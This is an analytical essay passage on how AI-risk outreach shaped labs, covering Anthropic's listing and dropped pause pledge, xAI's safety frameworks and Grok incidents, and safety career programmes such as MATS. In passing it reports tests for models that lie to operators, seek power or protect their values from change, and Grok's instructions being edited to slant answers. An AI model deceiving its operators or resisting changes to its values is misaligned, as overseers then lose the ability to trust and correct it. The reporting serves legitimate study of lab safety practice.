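Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, and the company was worth about $1.76 trillion by the close, though its value soon fell closer to $1 trillion. In its prospectus, Anthropic warned buyers of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Daniela Amodei spoke at the Nasdaq about the company's "safety-first" culture, while more than 100 people, including Coxon, demanded a ban on AI that builds better AI outside its San Francisco headquarters.

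The day before, the Center for AI Safety had published a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused it of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited the abandoned promise to pause. More than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November, including Max Tegmark, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker. The Center had also drafted the one-sentence warning about extinction that Dario Amodei signed in 2023.

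The signatures came from safety researchers but also from accelerationists, who want AI to advance faster and don't object to racing as such. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the centre, has advised Musk's xAI, a competitor. The statement also singles out a company that is in several respects more open than its rivals. But the two claims it relies on are true, and many of the signatories had nothing to gain from embarrassing a firm that employs their friends and may fund their work. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows think Anthropic "the most likely company to get everyone killed".

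In *Anthropic are the Good Guys* (2026), Vendrov argues that Anthropic will take whatever adds to its power if it can do so without looking worse than Altman. He believes that most of his former colleagues are sincere, and that this is part of the problem, because people who see themselves as the responsible adults find it easy to justify having more influence. He made up the essay's founding scene, and he offers no test for distinguishing a power-seeking company from a useful one that grew. Still, his account fits the February decision, because Anthropic could drop the promise and its staff could still see it as the most careful lab in the race.

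### The race to the top

Anthropic replies to all these critics that it has to compete to raise the other labs' safety standards. A spokesperson told Nolan that it wants to show that a company can build AI carefully and still succeed, and "to make safety something on which AI companies compete". If this works, the harm of adding another competitor has to be weighed against better practice at every lab.

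To show that Anthropic influenced a rival, one would need evidence that the rival adopted a practice after Anthropic did, and before a law, a government request or an accident gave it another reason to. The two versions of the practice should also share details that the rival would not have come up with alone. The best evidence would be internal emails, of the kind made public in *Musk v. OpenAI*, if the rival's managers said in them that they were copying Anthropic or were afraid of losing staff and customers to it.

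The safety frameworks are Anthropic's favourite example of its influence on other labs, and the dates fit, since it published its own before OpenAI and Google DeepMind did. However, the British government was by then asking for such policies, and METR was promoting its scheme to several companies at once, so either could explain the similarities. Anthropic did show that a lab could adopt such a policy without ruining itself, which must have made it harder for the others to refuse, and I would guess that their policies came some months sooner as a result.

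Competition for staff is a more plausible way for Anthropic to have influenced other labs. In 2024 OpenAI lost Jan Leike and John Schulman to Anthropic. A lab that loses people like that has a reason to treat the remaining ones better. But OpenAI closed its AGI Readiness team later that year, so any pressure the departures put on its managers was not enough to save the team.

The most awkward evidence comes from Anthropic, which gave up its promise to pause because its competitors were not making the same one. Pausing would have been the most burdensome practice, and by the company's own account, nobody had followed its lead and it was moving towards its competitors' position. Tests, reports and model documentation have spread through the industry, but they are relatively easy to adopt and governments also wanted them.

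### How the four links hold

The evidence that outreach reached Anthropic's founders and convinced them is as strong as such evidence gets for Dario Amodei, and good for Olah. It is weaker for Kaplan and missing for McCandlish, but these gaps matter less because Amodei set the tone. The decision to leave OpenAI had several causes, but the outreach was essentially the only cause of the decisions about how to build the new company. Without it, there would have been no trust staffed by people from GiveWell, no scaling policy, and no recruiter asking for two-thirds of an engineer's shares.

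Anthropic's safety culture has lasted better than a sceptic would have predicted in 2021. It survived enormous growth, and some staff are still willing to publish a failed experiment or say publicly that there is no plan. The same culture also produced another leading competitor in the race that Bostrom and Armstrong warned about, run by people who knew the warning well. The founders wrote one rule that could have taken the company out of that race, and they removed it nine months before they sold shares to the public.

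## xAI, a lab with weak safety practice and a founder who feared AI

Elon Musk had feared AI since 2012, and that fear was one reason he helped start OpenAI. In March 2023 he signed an open letter asking labs to pause work on their most advanced systems for at least six months. He launched his own lab, xAI, that July, before the six months were up. He ran it himself, without a parent company like Google or a nonprofit board above him, so xAI is the strongest test of the idea that a founder who fears AI will build a careful company.

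### Truth-seeking as a theory of safety

Musk was preparing the lab within weeks of the letter. In April he said he would launch "TruthGPT" to compete with Google's and Microsoft's chatbots, according to Silicon UK's *Elon Musk Launches AI Startup xAI* (2023). Fortune (2023) cites reports from the same month that he was talking to investors and had bought thousands of processors from Nvidia. The letter can look like an attempt to stall competitors while he caught up. But both the letter and the lab also fit his belief since 2015 that if nobody would stop, somebody he trusted had to build AGI, and by 2023 he trusted OpenAI as little as Google.

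He also thought AI could be made safe by making it "maximally curious" rather than by programming morality into it. In a discussion that TIME reported, he told two congressmen that an AI trying to understand the universe "is going to be pro-humanity". He reasoned that a universe with people in it is more interesting than one without them.

This is close to what Yudkowsky believed in 1998, and Bostrom's objection to Yudkowsky also applies to Musk. An AI could find people interesting without caring what happens to them, just as biologists find mice interesting but still harm them in experiments. Musk had once recommended the book in which Bostrom discusses this problem at length.

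A related but better idea is that an AI should be honest, because operators could control a powerful system much more easily if it truthfully reported what it was doing. But Musk's theory is about an AI wanting to know the truth, which is a different trait from telling it.

Fortune (2025) reports that Musk also used "truth-seeking" in a different sense, to describe the small number of guardrails on xAI's chatbot, Grok, which had an "Unhinged Mode" for deliberately offensive answers. Whether a chatbot gives offensive answers has little bearing on whether a superintelligence would spare humanity.

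### Who worked on safety

xAI's founding team came from OpenAI, DeepMind, Google Research and Microsoft Research, and The Decoder (2023) lists GPT-4 among the systems its members had worked on. The one person from the safety field whom the company named at its launch was an adviser, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety. In April, after reports of Musk's plans, Hendrycks had written that a new major developer "will likely increase competitive pressures" and that such pressures can lead companies to sacrifice safety. He advised the new developer anyway, and xAI went on to use several tests that he had helped to write. It announced no power for him to delay a release.

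The staff member responsible for safety was Jimmy Ba, a co-founder who also led research, according to Fortune (2026). In 2018, Joshua Achiam had warned Altman against giving one person both roles at OpenAI. Devin Kim, who joined in 2024 after safety-related work at the data company Scale AI, worked under Ba. Norman Mu led a team that produced xAI's first safety framework and its first model cards. The size of the team is unclear.

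### Four versions of a framework

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, xAI promised governments it would publish a safety framework. The draft it released the following February (xAI, 2025) covered only "future models not currently in development", so it did not apply to any Grok model then available. Most of its limits were placeholders, such as "X% (e.g. 15%)" for a practical virology test on which expert virologists averaged 22.1 per cent. The company promised a new version within three months but missed the deadline (Wiggers, 2025, *xAI's promised safety report is MIA*).

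The draft did contain some of the outreach's central ideas. xAI proposed to measure whether a model valued gaining power, spreading copies of systems like itself, or protecting its own values from change. Omohundro and Bostrom had expected almost any capable machine to have these intermediate goals. xAI (2025) left the proposed measurements out of the final version, published on 20 August 2025, and called exact scenarios of losing control "speculative".

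That left a limit on lying, measured by a test called MASK, which compares a model's answer to a neutrally worded question with its answer when pressed to lie. xAI would release a model if it lied less than half the time. The ailabwatch blog post *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* objected that MASK "has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment". That goes slightly too far, because a model that deceives its operators is harder to control, but a limit of one in two would stop very few models. The limit on misuse was stricter, requiring Grok to answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry.

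Later changes followed the law closely. In December 2025 xAI (2025) rewrote the framework to comply with a new Californian act and changed its definition of a catastrophe from more than 100 deaths to more than 50, the act's figure. The version of 30 June 2026 (xAI, 2026) takes its four areas of risk from the European Union's code of practice and no longer includes either numerical limit. xAI now says that it will proceed only if it judges the risks "acceptable", but it has not published what level of risk would be unacceptable. This is a common weakness. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) says that the frameworks of five companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, "have weak teeth".

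### Grok in public

In February 2025, users found that Grok's standing instructions told it to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder, blamed an employee who had come from OpenAI and said that Musk was not involved. He added that xAI had reversed the change as soon as people noticed, and that "the system is working as it should" because the company publishes these instructions. Publishing them did help, but the incident also showed that one employee could change what Grok told millions of people before anyone stopped him.

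On 8 July Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler", for which xAI later apologised. The next day the company released Grok 4 without a safety report. *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports* (Nolan, 2025) quotes Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, a competitor, who called this "reckless" and wondered which tests xAI had run. Hendrycks, who worked for xAI, replied that the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, but he gave no results. The two statements are compatible, and without the results nobody outside xAI could tell whether the tests had given it a reason to delay the release.

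Users also noticed that Grok 4 looked up Musk's opinions before answering questions about Israel and the Palestinians. xAI explained that the model, when asked for its opinion, reasoned that an AI has none and searched for what the company or Musk had said. The company changed the model's instructions and published them. The episode fits poorly with Musk's theory, because he had described Grok as seeking the truth, but it was using its owner's views to answer questions about a political dispute.

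The worst incident began around the end of 2025, when people used Grok to undress others in photographs. *Is safety is ‘dead’ at xAI?* puts the number of sexualised images at more than one million, including images of real women and children. The harm did not depend on superintelligence, and any company that opened an image generator to the public in 2025 could have foreseen it without a theory of AI goals.

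### What happened after the merger

SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, bought xAI on 2 February 2026. Eight days later Ba announced that he was leaving, so six of the twelve founders had now gone. At least 11 engineers left at about the same time, and Mu had gone too. In The Verge's *What's behind the mass exodus at xAI?*, one former employee said that the company had let the safety team go and that "Safety is a dead org at xAI". Another said in the same report, as quoted in Futurism's *Safety Last*, that Musk was making the model "more unhinged because safety means censorship, in a sense, to him".

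Many outlets repeated these remarks, but they come from two anonymous former employees. Musk's announcements partly support the remarks. He divided the company into four parts, for the chatbot, coding, images and video, and a project to imitate whole companies in software, and made none of them responsible for safety. Bloomberg's *Musk Restructures xAI's Teams After Co-Founders Depart* (2026) quotes him telling staff that "what matters is velocity and acceleration."

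Musk responded to the reports by saying that everyone's job is safety, according to MEXC's *Everyone’s job is safety* (2026). The IAEA's experts would have agreed, but they also wanted an independent safety unit.

Kim's lawsuit, filed that June, suggests what can happen without one. Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026) reports Kim's claim that Ba dismissed him in September 2025, just before Kim was due to present on safety to the company's leaders. Only weeks earlier, xAI had published a promise that staff could report breaches of its framework anonymously and without retaliation. *xAI fired an engineer who raised alarms about Grok safety* (2026) quotes the complaint, in which Kim alleges that Ba told him "AI will kill us all anyway" and misdescribed a coding model to avoid tests that European law required, until Musk intervened.

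These are allegations by Kim, who is seeking damages and became president of the Center for AI Safety shortly before he sued. They are also more damaging to Musk's deputy than to Musk, because Kim says that Musk told the company to test its models properly and that the deputy ignored the order.

The company, which now trades as SpaceXAI, has been slow to answer questions from outside. *'These firms owe it to the public'* (Stan, 2026) reports that New York's City Council had to subpoena it for a hearing on AI safety, while Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had agreed to testify under oath. It missed that hearing and came to a second one on 16 October, where the committee's chair found it "unable to produce answers to basic questions" (The Riverdale Press, *‘Unable to produce answers to basic questions’*, 2026). *xAI Safety* (Kang, 2026) reports that Kim also testified to the Council about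 Grok's risks. Politicians often speak severely at hearings, so the chair's criticism is weaker evidence of the company's reluctance than the subpoena, which its four competitors did not need.

### The company's case

xAI has a defence, and the evidence for part of it has improved. It says that people can watch Grok answering in public on X, Musk's social network, so it learns of faults quickly and corrects them. It also objects to safeguards that block legitimate work, which is a reasonable complaint, since a model that refuses to discuss viruses is of little use to a virologist.

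xAI's safety reporting has become more regular. Its *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), dated 7 April, covers malicious use, loss of control and manipulation. Grok 4.5 came out on 9 July without a card (Park, 2026, *SpaceXAI Ships Grok 4.5 at $2/$6*), but the company later published one dated 14 July. The Grok 4.6 card is dated the day the model was released, though the company corrected several of its safety results within a week.

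The results look respectable. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) reports that the model complied with 0.73 per cent of forbidden requests when testers tried to trick it, and refused 97.9 per cent of dangerous questions about biology. SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.7* (2026), published on 21 September, reports that an "entirely new safeguard stack" lets through 3.3 per cent of risky requests about hacking. Former employees had said there was no safety work at all, which may never have been true and was no longer true by the autumn.

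But nearly all of this concerns what users might do with Grok. Watching X works for catching insults, which the public sees at once, but it would be a poor way to find out that a model can help someone make a pathogen or is hiding what it does from its operators. The Grok 4.5 card describes the model's knowledge of dangerous biology as "sub-threshold", although the framework in force no longer gave a threshold. xAI writes that the card's "primary purpose" is to describe capabilities, and the card's selling points include the ability to help train new versions of Grok, which Anthropic tests for as a danger. The card addresses the possibility that frightened Musk in 2012, a machine that people cannot control, only with a few tests of honesty and flattery near the end.

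### Why the fear did not become a practice

One explanation is that Musk accepted that AI was dangerous but did not accept the proposed remedies. His theory of curiosity and his former employee's remark about censorship both support this. He knew about such remedies, since Altman had proposed a safety board to him in 2015, yet he founded xAI eight years later without anything similar. Perhaps he had concluded from OpenAI's history that boards and charters fail to constrain a lab. That would be understandable, but he would then have needed some other safeguard.

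Competition explains less of xAI's weak safety practice than it seems to. xAI started eight months after ChatGPT appeared, and Kim alleges that Ba would "rather release an unsafe model than a poor-performing one". A company in that position will be tempted to skip tests. But Anthropic also started well behind OpenAI, and writing up tests that a company has already run costs almost nothing compared with training a model. xAI also did not need an Unhinged Mode to compete. Its reports improved in 2026, when competition was at least as fierce, but by then California and the European Union were asking for them.

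Musk's control over the company explains the most about xAI's weak safety practice. By July 2023 he was running six companies, so any rule at xAI that depended on him applied only when he was paying attention. If Kim's complaint is accurate, Musk was paying attention when he intervened over the coding model, but not when Kim was dismissed about a month later. At Anthropic, Evan Hubinger could say in public that the company had no plan for superintelligence and keep his job. At OpenAI, directors with no shares could dismiss the chief executive, although the dismissal lasted only five days. Nobody at xAI had comparable protection or power. Musk could have used his control to enforce strict rules, but when he misjudged something or lost interest, no one else could make up for it.

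A fear of extinction may even have worked against caution, because someone who thinks the survival of the species depends on his arriving first will find it hard to see why a launch should wait for a report. In 2023, Reuters documented at least 600 previously unreported injuries at SpaceX, which some employees blamed partly on Musk's belief that the company was on an urgent quest to give humanity a refuge in space. SpaceX defends its safety record.

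Of the four links, contact is certain, and Musk's private messages from 2015 are good evidence of conviction. By 2023, however, he believed both that AI could destroy humanity and that a sufficiently curious AI would not want to. His decision to found xAI came partly from his fear of AI and partly from his quarrel with OpenAI, and it added the competitor that Hendrycks had warned about. The influence failed at the practice link. xAI uses Hendrycks's tests, which are the clearest sign of the safety field's influence on the company, but xAI alone decides what score would stop a release.

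## Workshops and career advice that sent engineers to the labs

Founders write a lab's rules, but the engineers who train and test its models are usually the first to see that something is wrong. From 2012, the outreach network tried to reach them directly through workshops, career advice and student groups. Most of the people it reached were students or junior programmers who did not yet have a say in how any lab worked.

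### Workshops for mathematicians and programmers

The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) split off from the Singularity Institute in 2012 to teach clear reasoning in multi-day workshops. That November the institute, about to rename itself MIRI, held its first research workshop, where Yudkowsky, Paul Christiano and two others spent a week on a problem in logic. Recruiting became a clearer aim in 2015 with the MIRI Summer Fellows programme, which CFAR ran and MIRI funded.

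MIRI's *2016 summer program recap* describes the programme's second year. Fourteen people, including undergraduates, start-up founders and assistant professors, attended for 16 days. They began with four days of CFAR's reasoning exercises, took a two-day course in MIRI's research agenda, and then worked together on problems from the agenda. MIRI had gained one full-time and two part-time researchers from the 2015 programme.

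Scott Garrabrant, a graduate student in mathematics at UCLA, attended the workshop in 2015. According to a case study CFAR published, he had been choosing between MIRI and an academic post in combinatorics. After the workshop, he finished his doctorate in five months so that he could start at MIRI sooner. But he had made progress on some of MIRI's research problems before he attended, so the workshop seems to have settled and sped up a decision he was close to making.

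The network's largest effort to reach working programmers was AI Risk for Computer Scientists, a workshop series that MIRI and CFAR ran from February 2018 until early 2020 in a former bed-and-breakfast in Bodega Bay, California. MIRI's *AI Risk for Computer Scientists* says that the four-day workshops were free, including travel from anywhere in the world. MIRI sought people such as functional programmers, who write software in a mathematically strict style, because it thought their way of thinking suited the problem. Staff estimated that there were about nine workshops a year with about 15 participants each. That makes roughly 270 places over two years, some taken by repeat participants.

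Arthur, a French researcher in logic, wrote one of the fullest accounts, *AIRCS workshop how I failed to be recruited at MIRI*, after MIRI turned him down. He had discovered MIRI through Yudkowsky's Harry Potter fan fiction, and he passed a quiz, two interviews and a paid two-day programming task before MIRI flew him to California. At the workshop, small groups practised techniques for examining their own beliefs and talked about their feelings in "circles". Anna Salamon of CFAR asked participants to list reasons why thinking about AI risk might be a bad idea, and one obvious answer was that it could help somebody build AGI sooner.

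Arthur said openly that he was not convinced the risk was as high as the staff believed. A MIRI employee told him that his questions showed he did not really understand the risk, and within days MIRI rejected him. Buck Shlegeris, the recruiter, replied that MIRI rejected Arthur because he had little background in AI safety, and both Shlegeris and Salamon disputed parts of the account. Whoever is right, a workshop that also serves as a job interview gives people a reason to sound persuaded. It also selects people who already agree, so the beliefs of the people MIRI hired are weak evidence of how persuasive the workshop was.

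MIRI wanted these recruits mainly for its own projects, and it lost much of its reason to pay for the workshops when it ended the research programmes it had been hiring for. Nobody has published a count of participants who went to the large labs. The clearest effect on a lab came indirectly through Shlegeris, who went on to run Redwood Research, one of the two outside groups that OpenAI let examine its records of the Hugging Face attack.

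### Career advice and student groups

80,000 Hours reached many more people. Benjamin Todd and the philosopher William MacAskill founded it in Oxford in 2011 to advise graduates on how to do the most good through their work, and it came to rank AI risk as the top problem to work on. It publishes career guides, runs a podcast and a job board, and advises people in one-to-one calls.

Neel Nanda, who now leads research on the inner workings of models at Google DeepMind, had one of those calls as a second-year student at Cambridge. He had read Yudkowsky's fan fiction at 14, attended a summer camp linked to the rationalist community, and made friends in the university's effective altruism group, but he still expected to go into finance. The adviser told him to stop demanding certainty about a whole career and find out what AI safety work was like, and introduced him to people who did it. In 2020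 he nearly accepted a job at the trading firm Jane Street, but instead he took three internships in AI safety, one of them at DeepMind, and then joined Anthropic.

Student groups drew people in more slowly. When Gabriel Wu arrived at Harvard, somebody gave him *The Precipice*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord's book on threats to humanity's survival. He joined seven to ten students who met weekly in a dining hall to discuss them. Older members pressed him to apply for a training course in Berkeley, which led to an internship at Redwood. He later ran Harvard's AI safety group and joined OpenAI's alignment team after several people persuaded him to. He thinks the older students mattered because they "wanted to make sure that I didn't get lost along the way".

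Both stories come from Asya Bergal's *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026). Bergal makes grants at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), whose team for this work gave away more than $150 million in 2025. She says she chose people whose work she admires, so the stories show how the programmes can work, but not how often they do. In both, somebody already in the field singled out a student and told him what to apply for next, which a book or website cannot do. Without that personal attention, it seems unlikely that either man would have reached the same lab by the same date.

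### MATS and the jobs its fellows took

Stanford students started the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars programme (MATS) in the winter of 2021–22. It came after the early outreach but drew on people and money from it. Fellows spend about 12 weeks on a research project in Berkeley or London. They receive a stipend and a mentor, who may work at Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. According to MATS, 446 fellows took part in its first four years. About 2,200 people applied for roughly 120 places in summer 2026.

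In 2024 MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programmes, and 72 of them (46 per cent) replied. Of these, 49 per cent were employed or interning in alignment and 29 per cent were doing alignment research independently. One person (1.4 per cent) worked on capabilities. Two more alumni reported capabilities work but replied too late to be counted, and including them would raise the share to about 4 per cent. Two of these three people were on Anthropic's pretraining team, which handles the first and largest stage of training, where a model gains most of its abilities. One of them described the job as "Alignment and pretraining".

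Other counts suggest that a larger share went into capabilities work. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* draws on more than 600 profiles of people from nine fellowships, including some in policy and journalism. Its compiler later estimated that about 4.5 per cent, or some 30 people, worked at leading labs outside the explicit safety teams. In the discussion under Bergal's post, someone from MATS said that eight alumni had safety jobs for every one in capabilities. The true share in capabilities is therefore probably between one in 70 and one in nine. The survey of 72 probably gives too low a figure, because people who have left for other work have less reason to answer questions from an AI safety programme.

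Either way, far more fellows go into safety than into capabilities. It is harder to say how many of the safety jobs are inside labs. MATS advertises more than 200 alumni at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, the UK's AI Security Institute, Redwood, METR "and more", a figure that combines labs with the organisations that inspect them. Fellows have also founded some of those organisations. Marius Hobbhahn says Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive their developers, would not exist without MATS.

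The programme seems to work partly as a credential. When MATS asked alumni in 2025 what they had gained, 32 named research or technical skill, 30 a stronger résumé, 24 professional connections and 21 a mentor's reference. A lab that hires one of them may be getting someone its own staff have already supervised. Little is known about what the fellows would have done without the programme, and MATS's *Impact Analyst* (2026), a job advertisement, describes the programme's understanding of its impact as "still more qualitative than it should be".

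### The funder's surveys of 2020 and 2023

Open Philanthropy made the most serious attempt to measure these influences. Eli Rose and Claire Zabel ran its first survey between September and November 2020. Advisers picked people who were doing or considering work on AI risk, biosecurity, or growing effective altruism and related communities, and whose careers they expected to do a great deal of good. Rose says some of the advisers worked for organisations the survey asked about. Open Philanthropy offered each person $200 for a questionnaire that took about three hours, and 217 of the 242 people invited answered. The respondents were unusual in that 61 per cent had studied at one of 15 top-ranked universities.

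The survey asked respondents how much 34 named organisations, writings and groups had increased the good they expected to do. Organisations received 60 to 70 per cent of the credit, writings 20 to 30 per cent, and student groups, local groups and discussion sites 10 to 20 per cent. 80,000 Hours, the Centre for Effective Altruism, local and university groups, Bostrom's institute, and the writings of Bostrom, Yudkowsky and the philosopher Peter Singer did well on every measure. CFAR, LessWrong and OpenAI did well on some measures and worse on others. By then, OpenAI was attracting people to the field as well as employing them.

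A separate question let respondents credit particular people they had talked to, and those conversations received about 30 per cent of the credit. Before the survey, Rose and Zabel had thought a few efforts might be a hundred times as influential as the rest. They found that influence was spread much more evenly, except among student groups, where Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard accounted for roughly half of the credit.

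In 2023 the funder asked a similar group of 329 people, including AI lab employees, to name the four most important influences on their careers. The question was open-ended, and respondents could give answers such as "my partner". Sixty per cent named at least one programme or organisation that the funder's team was supporting. The most relevant answers are below.

| Influence named among the top four | Share | People |
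|---|---|---|
| A university group | 25% | 82 |
| 80,000 Hours | 20% | 66 |
| Effective altruism conferences | 12% | 38 |
| Yudkowsky's writing | 11% | 37 |
| LessWrong | 4% | 12 |
| Bostrom's writing | 4% | 12 |
| MATS | 2% | 6 |

Yudkowsky's essays and fiction came up three times as often as Bostrom's work, although Musk and Altman recommended Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. A likely reason is that many of these people first met the ideas at school or university, where a long Harry Potter story can have more readers than a work of philosophy.

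The 60 per cent figure does not show how many careers the programmes caused, because everyone who answered was already in the field or close to it. Nor does it show what share of the programmes' participants entered the field. Rose acknowledges this, describing the 2020 data as mostly about success stories. People who attended a workshop and went back to their old jobs were unlikely to be invited to take the survey.

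The funder was also evaluating its own grants. Bergal warns that her team found some of the 2023 respondents through the programmes it was assessing, and that people may have thought of those programmes because the funder was asking. The choice of respondents can change survey results a lot. When 80,000 Hours surveyed its own users in 2022, 61 per cent called it the most influential resource for their careers. In Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2020*, which drew on a wider group of effective altruists, 37.1 per cent named the 80,000 Hours website as an important influence. The questions differ, so the choice of respondents explains only part of the gap.

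Memory adds a further distortion, because people recall a call with an adviser more easily than a gradual interest in computers that began at age ten. People in a movement also learn which conversion stories its members like to hear.

The programmes' effect depends heavily on how many people would have entered the field without them. If we assume, for illustration, that half of the people who named a funded programme would have done so, the 60 per cent falls to 30 per cent, or from about 197 people to about 99. If we assume four-fifths, it falls to 12 per cent. We can't tell from the surveys which assumption is closer. Julian Hazell, one of Bergal's colleagues, thinks he would probably have got into AI policy without the grant and fellowship that helped him, but much later. Because AI changes so fast, helping someone enter the field a year or two earlier has some value, but less than bringing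 in someone who would otherwise have had a different career.

The 60 per cent figure could also be too low, because some of the remaining 40 per cent may have come to the field through Yudkowsky's or Bostrom's writing, which was also outreach. The published results do not separate lab employees from everyone else, so the figure can't be applied to the labs specifically.

### What practising researchers made of the arguments

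Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford, avoided the worst of these problems by interviewing people whom nobody had recruited. In February and March 2022, Gates spoke with 97 AI researchers, nearly all of whom had presented papers at one of two leading machine learning conferences the year before. They discussed when very capable AI might arrive, and then two of the outreach network's main arguments, that highly intelligent systems will fail to optimise exactly what their designers intended and that they will have an incentive to avoid being switched off.

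About three-quarters of the researchers thought humanity would eventually build something like AGI, though many expected it to take more than 50 years. They were split on both arguments. Some who disagreed thought ordinary engineering would solve the problem along the way, since companies test products before releasing them. Others pointed out that humans are imperfectly aligned with one another and that society copes. Several worried more about people misusing AI. On the whole, the researchers accepted the case for AGI more readily than the warning, and Soares's four claims allow for that difference.

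Of the 55 people who told Gates whether they might work on alignment, 13 were potentially interested. The true share is lower, because Gates tended not to ask people who had rejected the arguments. Most of the 13 said they would need to learn more or have a specific problem to work on. Five or six months later, about half of those who replied to a follow-up said the interview had changed their beliefs in some lasting way, but only 15 per cent said they had done anything new at work because of it.

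If accurate, 15 per cent is a good result for a single conversation with a stranger. But people like to be polite to an interviewer they enjoyed talking to, and "anything new" could mean reading a paper. The drop from half to 15 per cent is the more useful finding, because it shows how many people can accept a worry without changing what they do. The interviews also took place before ChatGPT, and researchers who put AGI more than 50 years away in 2022 had less reason to act than they would have now.

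### Mechanize

People who know the arguments about AI risk well can also end up working to make AI more capable. Epoch AI, a research group, tracks the computing power, data and money behind AI. Open Philanthropy was its main funder, and people who worry about AI risk rely heavily on its figures. In April 2025 Tamay Besiroglu, one of its founders, left with two colleagues, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, to start a company called Mechanize. Its stated goal is to automate all work. It builds simulated offices and programming tasks for training AI agents by reinforcement learning, and sells them to labs that want more capable models.

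All three already knew the subject. Barnett had debated AI risk for years on the network's forums and become one of the network's better-informed critics, and Besiroglu and Erdil had studied how fast AI might transform the economy. They thought a machine takeover was much less likely than Yudkowsky did, and that automation would bring enormous benefits. They have since argued in an essay that full automation is inevitable, so the real choice is whether to hasten it. OpenAI's founders had started from a similar premise in 2015, but they claimed to be afraid of the technology.

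Some effective altruists were angry that Epoch, a group paid to study AI for the public good, had produced a company that speeds up AI development. The case involves only three people, and Epoch had hired them to measure AI, not to campaign against it. But it is evidence against the assumption that well-informed people will become cautious. Contact with the arguments gave these three the expertise to start a capabilities company, and the network's money had helped pay for that expertise.

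### Whether worried people should take lab jobs

80,000 Hours has never settled on simple advice about working at the leading AI companies. In its guide to these jobs, it gives the recommendation "it's complicated" and says that such a job may be the best option for some readers but that some roles could do serious harm. It considers safety research, security and policy more promising than work that mainly makes models more capable.

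The argument for joining a lab is that the newest models exist only inside the labs, and that someone will fill the safety jobs regardless of who applies. Joe Carlsmith reasoned this way when he joined Anthropic. A safety team of people indifferent to safety would also be less likely to object when an executive wants to launch early.

Raymond Arnold, who works on LessWrong, made the opposing case in July 2024, two months after OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team. He asked 80,000 Hours to remove OpenAI from its job board. OpenAI had broken a promise of computing power and used agreements that kept former employees quiet, so he thought it wrong to send the company newcomers who would trust the listing. 80,000 Hours kept the posts it judged to be about safety or security, which addressed the concern about capabilities work but not the concern about trust.

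Much of the argument about capabilities is over how to weigh new capabilities researchers against new safety researchers. A commenter under Bergal's post imagined a field with 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers, and a programme that adds 500 to each group. The ratio of capabilities to safety researchers falls from 10:1 to 7:1, so by that measure the programme has helped even though half its graduates went into capabilities work. The person from MATS went further, guessing that one new safety researcher could make up for as many as 100 new capabilities researchers.

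This argument works only if the ratio of safety to capabilities researchers is what matters. Adding 500 capabilities researchers shortens the time available for safety research, and if that research needs time more than it needs people, a better ratio may not make up for the loss. The example also assumes that the two kinds of work are separate, and the history of human feedback at OpenAI shows how easily they overlap. MATS has accepted since 2023 that training people who end up furthering capabilities is a real concern.

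In the same discussion, Oliver Habryka of LessWrong proposed instead judging a programme by whether it sends people to places where the incentives favour building more powerful AI, or into positions where their main incentive is to help others understand what is going on. By that standard a safety job at a lab is suspect too, because the employer pays partly in shares that gain value as its models become more capable. Another commenter said that if the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic counts as a result of such recruitment, the effort has probably done more harm than good. Bergal and Habryka both answered that anyone who blames the movement for the labs must also credit it for the people who now understand the danger. Bergal thinks that without the movement the world would face the same risks "more blindly" and with less time to prepare usefully.

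Habryka's test seems too strict for safety jobs. Rosie Campbell, Daniel Kokotajlo and Evan Hubinger all told the public things that no outsider could have known with the same authority. But Kokotajlo had to risk most of his family's wealth to do it, and a person who needs the salary is in a much weaker position to speak out. Habryka's argument is more convincing for capabilities jobs. An engineer who improves pretraining makes the models stronger every day, but can influence safety only if somebody asks.

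### How much the recruits could change

Everyone who attended these programmes encountered the safety arguments, and most of those who stayed in the field were convinced. The programmes were only partly responsible, because they looked for people who were already inclined to agree. Gates's interviews are a better guide to how the arguments affect an ordinary researcher, and the effect in those interviews was real but modest.

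People's convictions shaped their career decisions more than sceptics would expect. Nanda nearly went into trading, older students guided Wu at each step, and most MATS alumni who can be traced took the kind of job the programme intended. Even if half of these people would have ended up there anyway, without the outreach the labs' safety teams would be smaller and would have formed later. The early workshops contributed little to this directly, since they were small and MIRI wanted the recruits for itself. Student groups and 80,000 Hours did more, and much of their effect on the labs came after 2020.

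The recruits fell short in changing the labs' practices because they had little authority, not because they lacked conviction. They joined as junior employees at companies whose founders had already written the rules. They could run tests, publish their findings and resign. At OpenAI they helped delay GPT-4 but could not keep the computers they had been promised. Career advisers could not place a 23-year-old in a job with the power to stop a launch, because the labs had created hardly any such jobs.

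## Labs whose founders had little contact with the arguments

If labs the outreach never reached run the same tests and publish the same documents as labs it did reach, the early contact cannot have mattered much. The comparison group is Meta in the United States, Mistral in France, and DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) in China. The comparison is imperfect because, after ChatGPT, nobody running an AI company could avoid hearing about the risk of human extinction from AI. But no founder of these labs is known to have worried about it before the lab existed.

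### Why Meta's leaders were not persuaded

Meta's leaders heard the arguments early and rejected them. The company, then called Facebook, opened an AI lab in December 2013 under Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks. In November 2014 Mark Zuckerberg invited Elon Musk to dinner in Palo Alto, where LeCun and other colleagues tried to talk Musk out of his fears about AI. Cade Metz, who described the dinner in the New York Times in 2018, reports that Musk was not persuaded. In 2017 Zuckerberg said publicly that people who drum up doomsday scenarios were "pretty irresponsible".

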